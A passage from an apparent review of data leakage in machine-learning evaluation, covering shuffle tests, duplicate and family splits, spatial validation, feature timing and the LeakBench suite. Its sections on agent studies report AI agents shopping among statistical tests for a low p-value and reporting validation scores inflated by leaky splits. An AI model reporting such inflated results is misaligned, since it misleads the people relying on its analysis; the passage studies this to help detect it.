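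None of these tests reliably exposes an illegitimate feature, so testers also look for single columns that predict the outcome too well. They can score each column by itself, or remove the strongest one and measure how much the score falls. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, runs such a check automatically and allows no numeric column with an AUROC above 0.95 or below 0.05. Its audit rejected two datasets because a feature revealed the outcome.

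*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) uses a lookup rule that predicts the most common class for each value of a column. If L is the share of correct predictions and p is the share of rows in the largest class, the leakage score is (L − p) / (1 − p). With 90% of rows in one class, a column that gets 95% right scores 0.5. A column with a different value in every row always scores 1, because each value has only one outcome. The rule is therefore good at finding row identifiers, but a high score for a column with many values doesn't show that the column can predict anything in new data.

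These checks work well for features that define the outcome. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), every model reached an accuracy of at least 98.75% when its inputs included measurements that doctors use to diagnose the disease. But a strong feature can be legitimate. In the data of Kaufman's group, war in the previous year predicts civil war with a score of 0.975, which is above *PaMIR*'s limit, but the feature is legitimate because a forecaster would know it in time. The fall in score after removing a feature measures how much the model relies on it, but the data alone can't establish whether the feature was available at prediction time.

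The checks also miss weaker leaks. In the ovarian cancer study, the noisy copy of the outcome had an AUROC of 0.77 by itself, below the 0.95 at which Korkmaz's scan flagged columns. Adding that copy and two other leaking inputs still raised the pipeline's score from 0.717 to 0.810. Removing one column may change the score little if other columns contain the same information, as in Muchlinski's data, where the answer was spread over dozens of columns.

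### "Too good to be true"

Researchers often discover leaks because a score looks impossible. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study that predicts which engineering students will drop out, first obtained perfect scores in every test fold, which the paper calls "virtually impossible" for noisy educational data. Removing the leaking variables lowered the F1 score to about 0.94. That is still very high, and the score alone can't show whether another leak remains.

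The rule requires a known ceiling, and few real problems have one. To test AI scientist systems, Luo and colleagues created a ceiling by flipping a fixed share of the labels. Without one, people judge a score by what they expect, and they can be wrong in either direction. Muchlinski's random forest scored 0.95 with a leak, which is lower than the 0.974 the Kaufman group's model scored on different data after correction.

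Small inflation is even harder to notice. Roth found that picking the best of ten random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) by test score added 0.045 to the AUROC on average, and using test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008. A rise from 0.75 to 0.795 looks like ordinary progress and can be enough to put a new method ahead of an old one.

### Running the agent itself on altered data

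Rerunning an agent's final script leaves out the choices the agent made while writing it. If the agent tried 30 versions and kept the best, a full shuffle test has to repeat that search. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) reran a whole agent this way in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, though on questions about relationships in data instead of prediction tasks. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

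For each dataset, the agent did 100 runs on the real data and 100 on data in which every column had been shuffled separately, which destroys all relationships. Every run also included one of five changes that should not affect a careful analyst:

- extra columns of irrelevant data
- generic column names
- column names in the wrong order
- a statement that the answer is probably yes
- a statement that the answer is probably no

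The study then applied two checks. The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on real data is significantly above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the distributions of answers on real and shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means the distributions are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

To test the checks, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced each dataset's outcome with an artificial one in which the inputs explained none, 1% or 10% of the variation. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally moved towards yes and the overlap shrank. The two exceptions were questions that asked about an effect in the opposite direction.

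On the original outcomes, five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows four of these 11 datasets.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 |
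| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 |

According to the paper, a yes is not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was no. In the sixth, the school question, it leaned towards yes, but its answers were not clearly different from those it gave on noise. The larger concern is that single runs varied so much that a user who ran the agent once could have received a yes on any of the 11 questions.

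The agent sometimes gave a strong yes even on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues found that it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. A second agent, which reviewed the code and the answers, was poor at predicting the results of repeat analyses. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

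Passing both checks does not rule out leakage. Shuffling every column breaks the link between an illegitimate feature and the outcome, just as it does for a legitimate feature. An agent that relies on an illegitimate feature will therefore still answer yes on the real data and no on the shuffled data.

### When one run takes hours

If training takes six hours, 19 shuffled reruns take almost five days and 99 take nearly 25, unless they run in parallel. For a simulation with 9,000 datasets, Korkmaz estimated that refitting the model for each of 200 shuffles would have raised the running time from 75 minutes to over 100 hours. Korkmaz therefore fitted each model once and shuffled the labels against its finished predictions. This shortcut tests only whether the predictions are related to the outcome, so it flagged 84% of the clean pipelines when the data contained a real signal.

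A tester can save time by doing fewer reruns, and about ten are often enough to see whether the shuffled scores centre on chance. A tester who has planned 99 reruns can stop once five have matched or beaten the real score, because p can no longer be 0.05 or lower. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) develops more general rules for stopping early. The tester can also run the pipeline on a small sample of the rows. This can reveal faulty feature selection, but it usually exaggerates how much the fault inflates the score on the full data.

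Repeating an agent's search takes far longer. Thirty training runs of six hours take 180 hours, and 19 shuffled searches would take 20 weeks on the same machine. In the Sanity Checks study, five to ten runs on real data were enough to classify eight of the 11 datasets reliably. The mortgage question needed about 100 runs, and the school question usually got a different classification with fewer than about 50 runs than with all 100. One shuffled search is still worth running for a model that is slow to train, because an AUROC of 0.70 on a large test set would be very unlikely to come from luck.

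## Test sets related to the training data or unsuited to the claim

Correct code can still produce an inflated score if the test records resemble the training records more closely than future cases will. Two X-rays of one patient, two variants of one protein and two measurements from neighbouring days share information that a model can exploit. A test set can also be separate from the training data but unsuited to the claim, for example if it leaves out the hard cases or covers an unusual year. Software can measure how similar records are, but whether the similarity is a fault depends on what the study claims.

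### Exact and near duplicates

Exact copies are the easiest to find. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and identical files get identical codes, so a program can check 10,000 X-rays by sorting their codes. But an ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can't match an image to a cropped, resized or reformatted copy. Perceptual hashes encode the coarse pattern of light and dark, so similar images get similar codes. A program can also use a trained neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then search for the closest pairs. Ten thousand images form about 50 million pairs, few enough for an ordinary computer to compare.

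A search for near duplicates needs a similarity cutoff, and no cutoff suits every dataset. Chest X-rays of two healthy strangers can look more alike than two X-rays of one patient before and after a lung collapses. In tables, even exact matches can be coincidental. A survey with ten yes-or-no questions allows only 1,024 different sets of answers, so among several thousand respondents, many different people will have identical rows. Deleting those rows would make the data less representative. Telling copies from coincidental matches requires a record number, a timestamp, or knowledge of how the file was created.

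### Several records from one person

If the file contains a patient number, one line of code can keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues list group-aware versions of most common ways to split data. But the user still has to choose the group, for example by telling Korkmaz's package which column to use when splitting by subject, laboratory batch, study or time.

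Baygin and colleagues advise grouping the data by whatever will be new when the model is in use, such as a record, a patient, a session, a device or a medical centre. If a model will read eye scans of new patients, both eyes of each patient need to be on the same side of the train-test split. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of tissue, but tested the model on further images of patients from the training data. Repeating such a split with many random seeds makes the average score more stable, but it still measures performance on known patients.

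The effect can be large. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a biomechanics result that fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when the model was tested on participants it had not been trained on. The paper is about leaks from physical pipes that carry gas and liquid, where it is less obvious how to group the data. Two pressure recordings made at the same flow rates, even at different times in a session, are more alike than two made seconds apart at different flow rates. A program that split the recordings by time would therefore still put similar recordings in both the training and test sets. The paper holds out one combination of flow rates at a time, which requires knowing how the experiment worked.

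Keeping related questions together when splitting the data sometimes hardly changes the result. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers from language models, used a set of questions about scientists, with several per person. One detector had an AUROC of 0.917 when the questions were split at random and 0.908 when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split.

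### Duplicates and families in brain scans

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways a test set can be related to the training set, using the same data. A connectome is a map of the connections between brain regions, and the researchers mostly derived theirs from how strongly the regions' activity rises and falls together. A linear model used these maps to predict young people's age, their score on a reasoning test and their attention problems. In one run, the researchers duplicated 20% of the participants before splitting the data. In another, they let members of the same family fall on both sides of the split.

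The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in a dataset of up to 605 participants.

| Outcome | Clean split | 20% of participants duplicated | Families divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The duplicates inflated the score most for attention problems, which the clean model could not predict at all. With duplicates, that score was about as high as the genuine result for reasoning. Average estimates of the inflation, such as Sharma's 1.5 points of AUROC, can therefore be far too low when the signal is weak.

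Dividing families between the training and test sets barely changed the scores, even though relatives have similar brains. This was partly because 471 of the 605 participants had no relative in the data. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 563 pairs of twins from a larger dataset. Dividing the pairs raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and by 0.02 for the other two outcomes. An agent could use general knowledge about heredity to decide to check for relatives, but it would have to compare scores with families divided and kept together to measure how much they matter.

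The fault can matter even though its average effect is small. In samples of 100 people, splitting families between the training and test sets changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. It also changed the model's weights, which correlated with the clean model's weights at 0.79 to 0.94. A study that uses the weights to identify which brain connections matter could reach a different conclusion even if its score is right.

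### Related proteins and molecules

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences and functions, so a model can do well on a test protein by recognizing its similarity to relatives in the training data. Protein datasets rarely list each protein's family, so software has to infer it from amino acid sequences or three-dimensional shapes.

In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) examined models that use two proteins' sequences to predict whether the proteins interact. Published studies typically reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. Almost all of them had split the protein pairs at random, so most proteins in the test pairs also appeared in training pairs with other partners.

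Bernett and colleagues scrambled the interactions in the training data to find out what the models had learned. Each protein kept roughly the same number of partners, but the partners were random. Some models still reached up to 97% accuracy on the real test pairs. They could do this by learning which proteins usually appear in interacting pairs, regardless of partner. The researchers then divided all proteins into two groups with as little similarity between them as possible, trained on pairs from one group and tested on pairs from the other. Accuracy fell to about chance. On a new dataset built on the same principle, the best method reached 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

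Which score counts as corrected depends on the claim. Earlier researchers sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in training, and accuracy usually fell with each protein that was new to the model. A laboratory looking for further partners of well-studied proteins could reasonably use a test in which both proteins are familiar. The published figures are doubtful even for that purpose. In two of the datasets, the interacting pairs included a few proteins with very many partners, while the non-interacting pairs were drawn evenly across proteins. The models could therefore distinguish interacting from non-interacting pairs by how many partners the proteins had, which would not help if a biologist chose the candidate pairs differently.

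Splits also differ in how well they separate training and test data. The *Addendum* published in 2026 for DataSAIL, a program that splits biological data, measured the similarity left between the parts of Bernett's dataset. The scaled value was 0.3642, compared with 0.0465 for a split made by DataSAIL. DataSAIL is built to reduce similarity, so it should do well on this measure, and its lower value doesn't show that its split gives a better test. Models already performed close to chance on Bernett's stricter test, so further separation could remove little inflation from their scores.

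In drug design, a leak can change which method looks best. Most models that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein train on a dataset called PDBbind and report their results on a benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the two datasets by the protein's shape, the molecule's chemical structure and its position in the protein. They found close matches in the training data for 49% of the test cases. Comparing only protein sequences could have missed some of these matches. In one example, the two proteins share only 53% of their sequence but have identical binding pockets.

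Graber and colleagues wrote a program that predicts the binding strength of each test case by averaging those of the five most similar training cases. The program learns nothing about chemistry, yet its predictions correlated at 0.716 with the measured values, which is competitive with some published neural networks. They then removed the training cases that closely matched test cases, along with many that resembled each other, and retrained existing models. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

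| Model | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy (2018) | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS (Graber and colleagues) | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy's error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30, and the model lost its lead over GEMS. The size of the correction is uncertain for two reasons. The filter kept lookalikes whose binding strength differed from the test case by more than a factor of ten, because such cases can teach a model that small changes matter. Many of the remaining lookalikes therefore suggest a wrong answer, which may push the cleaned scores too low. GEMS may also have an advantage, since its developers improved its design after a poor first result on this benchmark. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already divided the same collection by similarity and added a test set of structures published since 2020. These newer structures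 can still closely resemble older records, even though they cannot be copies of them.

### How close is too close

The usual way to separate proteins is to cluster them and assign whole clusters to training or test. The result depends on the similarity cutoff and on how strictly the program applies it. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) show this in *Refnd*, where they predicted how well each of 11,059 peptides, short chains of amino acids, stops the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared a random split with splits made by MMseqs2, a standard clustering program, and by their own program, Refnd. Both programs should prevent any test peptide from sharing more than half its sequence with a training peptide. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured potency over ten splits with equal amounts of training data.

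| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

MMseqs2 takes shortcuts to save time, so it can put similar peptides in different clusters, and many test peptides were still more similar to a training peptide than the cutoff allowed. Refnd links every pair it finds above the cutoff and keeps linked peptides together. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three must stay together even if A and C have little in common, and such a chain can include most of the dataset. Refnd therefore splits large groups at their weakest points and deletes any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. With this strict separation, the neural network no longer outperformed the linear model.

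None of this shows that 50% is the right cutoff. Lavertu and colleagues recommend deriving the cutoff from the model's intended use. A researcher collects a sample of the peptides the model will assess, measures how far each is from its nearest relative in the training data, and chooses the cutoff that gives the test peptides similar distances. The cutoff will be loose if a company is making small changes to known peptides and strict if it is searching for new families. An agent can do the calculation, but someone has to supply the sample or describe the use.

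### Neighbouring places

Places near each other tend to have similar soil, climate and vegetation. If an ecologist measures trees in a few dense clusters and splits the measurements at random, most test points have a training point close by. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects results from earlier studies that scored the same maps both ways. The figures are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average everywhere.

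| Map | Random test points | Test points kept at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Forest biomass, central Africa | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Soil nematodes, worldwide | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Specific leaf area, worldwide | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Software can measure autocorrelation, which is how closely measurements resemble each other at a given distance, and find the distance at which it fades. A common remedy is to cut the map into blocks and assign whole blocks to training or test. *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (2025) reported an F1 score of 0.93 from a random split that put pixels from the same forest plot in both training and test, and then used 60-metre blocks for its final model. Blocks still touch at their borders, so a model that classifies each pixel from a square of neighbouring pixels can use part of the training area during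 the test. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out that the gap between blocks should depend on how much of the surroundings the model uses.

Ecologists disagree about whether the lower scores in the table are the true ones. Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that spatial splits are the wrong way to assess a map, because they test the model on places much farther from its data than most of the map is. Linnenbrink and colleagues reproduced and extended their simulation, which uses forest biomass in the Amazon basin and treats a simulated map as the truth, so that the real error is known. When the sample points were scattered at random over the whole area, random splits estimated the error about correctly and spatial blocks greatly overestimated it. When the points were clustered, random splits underestimated the error.

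Their solution resembles the one for peptides. The program measures how far the places on the map are from the nearest sample point, then splits the data so that test points are as far from the training points as those places are from the samples. This worked in every scenario except transfer to a completely new region, where even spatial blocks gave overly optimistic scores. That exception matters for *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), which reports a random and a spatial score as bounds on true performance. Reporting both is more informative than choosing one, but in a new region true performance can be worse than either score. Only a random sample of places from the whole mapped area gives an unbiased estimate, and an agent can't get such a sample by splitting its existing data differently.

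### Test sets that leave out part of the population

Some test sets leave out the cases a model would find hardest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the most difficult to diagnose. They also cite models that learned to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays but did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produce images in subtly different ways.

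If the file has a hospital column, a program can hold out each hospital in turn. It can also compare the ages or diagnoses in the test set with published figures for the population. It cannot find patients someone removed before sharing the file, unless a document mentions the exclusion.

Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, audited a pipeline that detected autism with a reported accuracy of 0.999. Most of the inflation came from two questionnaires whose answers effectively give the diagnosis. After repairing five leaks, they tested models on the brain scans of 871 people, holding out each of 17 scanning sites in turn, and got AUROCs between 0.648 and 0.682. One model, a neural network, did worse than chance at two sites, so a test at a single site could have been very misleading.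 An earlier blind competition gives a better idea of how much performance drops at a new site. Its best entries scored about 0.80 on hidden data and 0.72 at an external site.

The audit also contains a borderline case. Scanners differ, so researchers usually standardize the measurements within each site. Standardizing with the held-out site's own scans, without their diagnoses, raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 for some models. Ubaida and colleagues count this as a leak because their claim is about an unseen scanner. But a hospital that could collect a batch of scans before using the model could legitimately do the same.

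### Agents and overlapping time windows

In forecasting, records with different dates can still share part of their answer. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, tested whether research agents notice this. Their company runs a forecasting platform with data on futures, contracts to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Each row has 178 inputs describing one financial instrument on one trading day, labelled an "era". The researchers hid the dates and instrument names so that a language model couldn't use its memory of market history. The target is the instrument's return over 20 trading days, adjusted for volatility and ranked against the other instruments.

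The target for a given day covers the returns from two to 21 days later, so it shares 19 of its 20 daily returns with the next day's target. The inputs also hardly change from one day to the next. If an agent holds out a fifth of the days at random, about 96% of the held-out days have the day before or the day after in the training data. The model can then match a held-out day's inputs to those of the neighbouring day and output the target it learned for that day. The standard remedy is to validate on a later period and leave a gap before it, because targets overlap until the days are 20 apart.

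Bencsik and colleagues wrote ten prompts, ranging from a detailed recipe to the bare request to "train a model which scores high". They ran each prompt five times with agents based on each of four Anthropic models, and 184 of the 200 runs produced valid predictions. In 162 of these, the agent reported its model's correlation on validation data the agent had chosen. The researchers compared this figure with the model's correlation on four later years, for which the agents had no answers. Typical correlations on those years were around 0.11, so an agent that overstated its result by 0.2 reported almost three times the actual value.

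In 26 of the 28 runs that held out random days, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above its actual score. In the 115 runs that validated on days in time order, the claims were nearly always accurate, with a median difference of −0.009. The order mattered so much partly because, even without a gap, only the first 19 days of a later validation period overlap with the training targets. The table shows the results by model. Its first column covers the third to ninth prompts, which let the agent choose how to validate (35 runs per model).

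| Model | Runs that held out random days | Claims over 0.2 too high, all prompts | Median claim minus score, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0 of 45 | −0.009 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 of 45 | −0.004 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 18 of 42 | +0.014 |
| Haiku 4.5 | not reported | 16 of 30 | +0.243 |

Sonnet's median looks harmless because slightly more than half of its claims were sound. On the third prompt, which asked for boosted trees trained on ranks, its median claim was 0.400 too high. Its models also performed poorly on that prompt, with a median score of 0.056 compared with 0.115 for Opus. Tuning on a score inflated by leakage may have led Sonnet to choose models that memorize, but the study didn't test this.

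Several Opus and Fable agents detected the leak and chose a split that kept neighbouring days apart. The paper doesn't quote what they looked at, but the agents knew from their prompts that each row was one instrument in one era, and nearly all the prompts explained that the score was a correlation within each era. No prompt mentioned that the target extends 20 days ahead. An agent could discover the overlap by finding rows with almost identical inputs in consecutive eras and checking that their targets also agree. It could also validate with and without neighbouring days kept apart and notice the large difference. Or it could rely on general knowledge, since financial targets often cover several days. The data contained the proof, but an agent needed some understanding of forecasting to look for it. Time may also have mattered, since a typical Sonnet run took three minutes and a typical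 Fable run took 15.

One prompt told the agents to validate on blocks of consecutive eras, with a gap between training and validation. No claim on that prompt was more than 0.049 too high, even from Haiku. This suggests all four models can follow the correct procedure when the prompt describes it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the same prompt asked for ridge regression, a linear model that can't memorize individual days as boosted trees can.

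The gap between 18 runs and none is hard to explain by luck, but Bencsik and colleagues relied on the agent's own report of how it had validated each run, and they chose their analyses after seeing the results. All the runs also used the same market history.

### A clean test on an unusual year

The platform also offered a practice board, which scored predictions on the year after the training data. A gap of 41 trading days separated that year from the training data, so the practice score had no leak of this kind. It was still misleading, because the market that year went against its long-term patterns. In the ten-prompt experiment, 96% of the valid runs would have had a negative score on the practice year, while 98% had a positive score in all four years that followed.

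In further experiments on the platform, agents could see their practice scores and then bet virtual money on their models. Eight agents inverted their predicted rankings of the instruments because of their practice scores. Five of them did so even though their own validation score was positive. Of the 25 bets on inverted rankings, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other bets.

The practice year contained many thousands of rows, but for a claim about future years it was a single example. The agents could have compared it with the 25 years of training data. At a public event in New York, one agent investigated by submitting single inputs as if they were complete models. An input's performance in the first scored round had a correlation of 0.46 with its performance in the training data and 0.00 with its performance in the practice year.

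## Features that would not be known at prediction time

Even a representative test set that is well separated from the training data gives an inflated score if the model's inputs include information that won't be available when the prediction is made. The chest drain is one such illegitimate feature, and it stays in the X-ray images however the archive is split. Finding these features requires knowing when each value became available, which is often not recorded in the script or the data.

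### Treatments, lengths of stay and overwritten fields

A treatment can reveal the diagnosis that a model is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study whose model predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUROC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticized the model in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*. Five of its six most important inputs were common drugs for high blood pressure, and it may therefore have been finding people who already had the condition but whose records didn't list it yet. The three researchers couldn't measure the inflation in that study, so they demonstrated the effect with records of COVID-19 patients. They used a model that predicts admission to intensive care, and its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission. When they removed that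 input, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and the precision from 0.49 to 0.17.

A patient's total length of stay is known only once the patient has left or died. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its model, meant to predict death from the first 48 hours in intensive care, was mistakenly given this value along with each patient's age and sex. Longer stays go with more deaths, so the value gave the model information about the outcome. The paper's new results replace all the earlier ones.

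A field that starts out legitimate and changes later is harder to notice. In ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, the enrolment field first gives the number of patients the researchers plan to recruit. Once the trial ends, it gives the number who joined, which for a trial that stopped early is the number who had joined by then. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how much this reveals about whether a trial ran to completion, using 675 late-stage cancer trials and the registry's archive of earlier versions of each record.

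| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
| Actual divided by planned enrolment | 0.755 |
| Boosted trees, all fields including actual enrolment | 0.716 |
| Boosted trees, all fields except enrolment | 0.556 |

Planned enrollment has no predictive value, and most of the tree models' predictive skill came from the actual enrollment that overwrote it. The typical completed trial had recruited 102% of its planned patients, and the typical stopped trial 47%. The ratio of actual to planned enrollment therefore predicts the outcome better than a model that uses every field in the current record.

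### The availability rule

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for agents that build clinical models, states the rule formally. Each task has a prediction time, t_pred. A feature j whose value becomes available at time t_j is labeled A_j = 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred, and A_j = 0 otherwise. The model may use only features labeled 1. A derived feature gets the lowest label among its sources, so it is allowed only if all of them are. For a prediction at admission, age is labeled 1 and length of stay is labeled 0. A risk score computed from both is labeled min(1, 0) = 0, however little weight it gives to length of stay.

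A single column can mix values that were known at prediction time with values that were not. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), a coding agent based on Grok 4.5 wrote database queries to create new inputs for tasks about event invitations. Two of these inputs, "sql_hist_ignore_rate" and "sql_hist_repeat_rate", were supposed to summarize outcomes from the past week, which would have been legitimate. But if a prediction fell in the middle of a week, the average could include other users' outcomes from later in that week, even though the names suggest history. The researchers found the fault by reading the agent's log and asking the agent to check its own work, and they excluded both inputs from their main results.

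Applying the rule also requires deciding what counts as available. MIMIC, a widely used public database of hospital records, has two times for each laboratory result in its *labevents* table. According to the documentation, "charttime" is usually when staff took the sample, and "storetime" is when the result reached the laboratory system, where staff could have seen it. Documentation for an older version of MIMIC gives the delay as 4 to 12 hours. If a model makes its prediction 24 hours after admission, a blood sample taken at hour 23 counts as available by charttime, but usually not by storetime. Even a heart rate can have two times, as in the MIMIC documentation's example of a nurse's reading charted at 04:00 but validated at 04:40.

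Every record needs a prediction time, including records of patients who never had the event. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common mistake in studies of sepsis. Researchers use the data from admission to onset for patients who developed sepsis, but the entire stay for the others. The number of hours since admission then helps to tell the two groups apart. Each feature would be known at prediction time, but the outcome still leaks into the data because the researchers used it to decide where each record ends.

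A feature can be available in time and still make the prediction pointless. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment. The disconnection is recorded before the death, but everyone at the bedside already knows what will happen. One remedy is to predict a different event, such as a transfer to palliative care. Clinical notes pose a similar problem. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that doctors write about discharge plans before the discharge, so filtering out all later notes leaves those plans in. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that designers need more than a "no time machine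 rule", which only excludes information from the future, and should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

### Where the times come from

Reading the code can't reveal whether the enrolment column holds the planned or the actual number, because a script loads the trial registry the same way in both cases. Correlations don't reveal it either, because a column that correlates strongly with the outcome can be a cause, an early sign or a consequence of it. Actual enrolment by itself scores 0.659, too low to trigger an automatic check for suspiciously strong columns, and a much stronger column in the civil-war data was legitimate. Shuffling the labels exposes several kinds of leak, so Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues go too far in concluding that no statistical method can point out leakage, but their conclusion holds for the timing of a feature when the data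 contain no times.

*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how a detector that relies on statistics can go wrong. The detector flags columns according to how much they contribute to a model's predictions. On a clean task about ignored event invitations, it removed 17 columns, which lowered the F1 score from 0.722 to 0.622. On a task about clicks on advertisements, it removed none of the 20 leaking columns, but this did no damage because the model's score was the same with and without the leak.

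The time when each feature became known has to come from people who know how the records were created, or from their documentation. According to the page on MIMIC's table of diagnosis codes, *diagnoses_icd*, hospitals bill diagnoses at discharge, and trained staff choose the codes by reading signed notes. The table has no time column, so someone with only the data might reasonably assume that a patient's diagnoses were available during the hospital stay.

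In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in the MIMIC-IV database. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than published models that also used vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. Some of the most influential codes were for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. A less obvious code, for superficial injury to the cornea, was the 17th most important input to the boosted-tree model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor conditions when a patient is otherwise stable. Few people would exclude that code based on its name, but the time at which hospitals assign diagnosis codes is a reason to exclude the whole table.

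Researchers have made this mistake despite the warning in the documentation. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, starting with the most cited from each year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome during the same hospital stay, 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs. An agent with access to a data dictionary could also ignore its warnings.

Many hospitals mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission, but a positive mark does not mean the diagnosis had been recorded by then, because US rules tell coders to assign the mark after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use the time at which the hospital's system stored each value, to fix the prediction time in advance, and to ask clinicians and data staff about every candidate input. They also want papers to state the source and assumed timing of each class of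 variable. If no reliable time exists, the safe choice is to leave the variable out, as the intensive-care study did with diagnosis codes.

### The three datasets in LeakBench

Bao and colleagues built LeakBench to test whether agents follow the availability rule when breaking it would raise their score. In every task, the agent builds a model that predicts death in hospital. The data come from artificial records, MIMIC-IV, and the summary pages of inpatient records from 12 Chinese hospitals.

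| Data | Share who died | Prediction time | Features that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records from several hospitals | about 8% | admission | later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, 430,731 admissions to one US hospital | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| Chinese hospitals, 1,793,961 admissions | 0.52% | admission | diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

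In the artificial records, it is certain which features leak, because the program that generates the records makes complications, procedures and length of stay depend on whether the patient dies. Bao and colleagues set the strength of the leak to match one of their own studies of real patients, in which AUPRC rose from 0.242 to 0.444. Separate evidence of how large such leaks are in practice therefore has to come from the two real datasets. The Chinese data covered 14 hospitals, but the researchers excluded two with implausibly low recorded mortality.

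The agent submits its feature list, model type and evaluation method, and the suite applies six checks. A submission fails if it uses a feature that breaks the availability rule or has the same patient in training and test data. The other four checks cover whether predicted risks match observed death rates, whether the agent reports results for each hospital, how it handles patients with unfamiliar diagnosis codes, and whether acting on the predictions would be better than treating everyone or no one. The suite gives no overall score because Bao and colleagues expect agents would learn to maximize that too.

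The additional checks find problems that a single AUROC doesn't show. In the Chinese data, a model with an AUROC of 0.925 over all hospitals reached only 0.866 at the worst one. In the artificial data, two models without leaks did about as well as guessing (AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.49) on patients at a new hospital with diagnosis codes the models hadn't seen. A model that referred those patients to a human passed the check. In the real hospitals, AUROCs for comparable patients stayed between 0.84 and 0.96, so an unfamiliar code is a reason for caution but not proof that a prediction is bad.

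### Leaking with and without a language model

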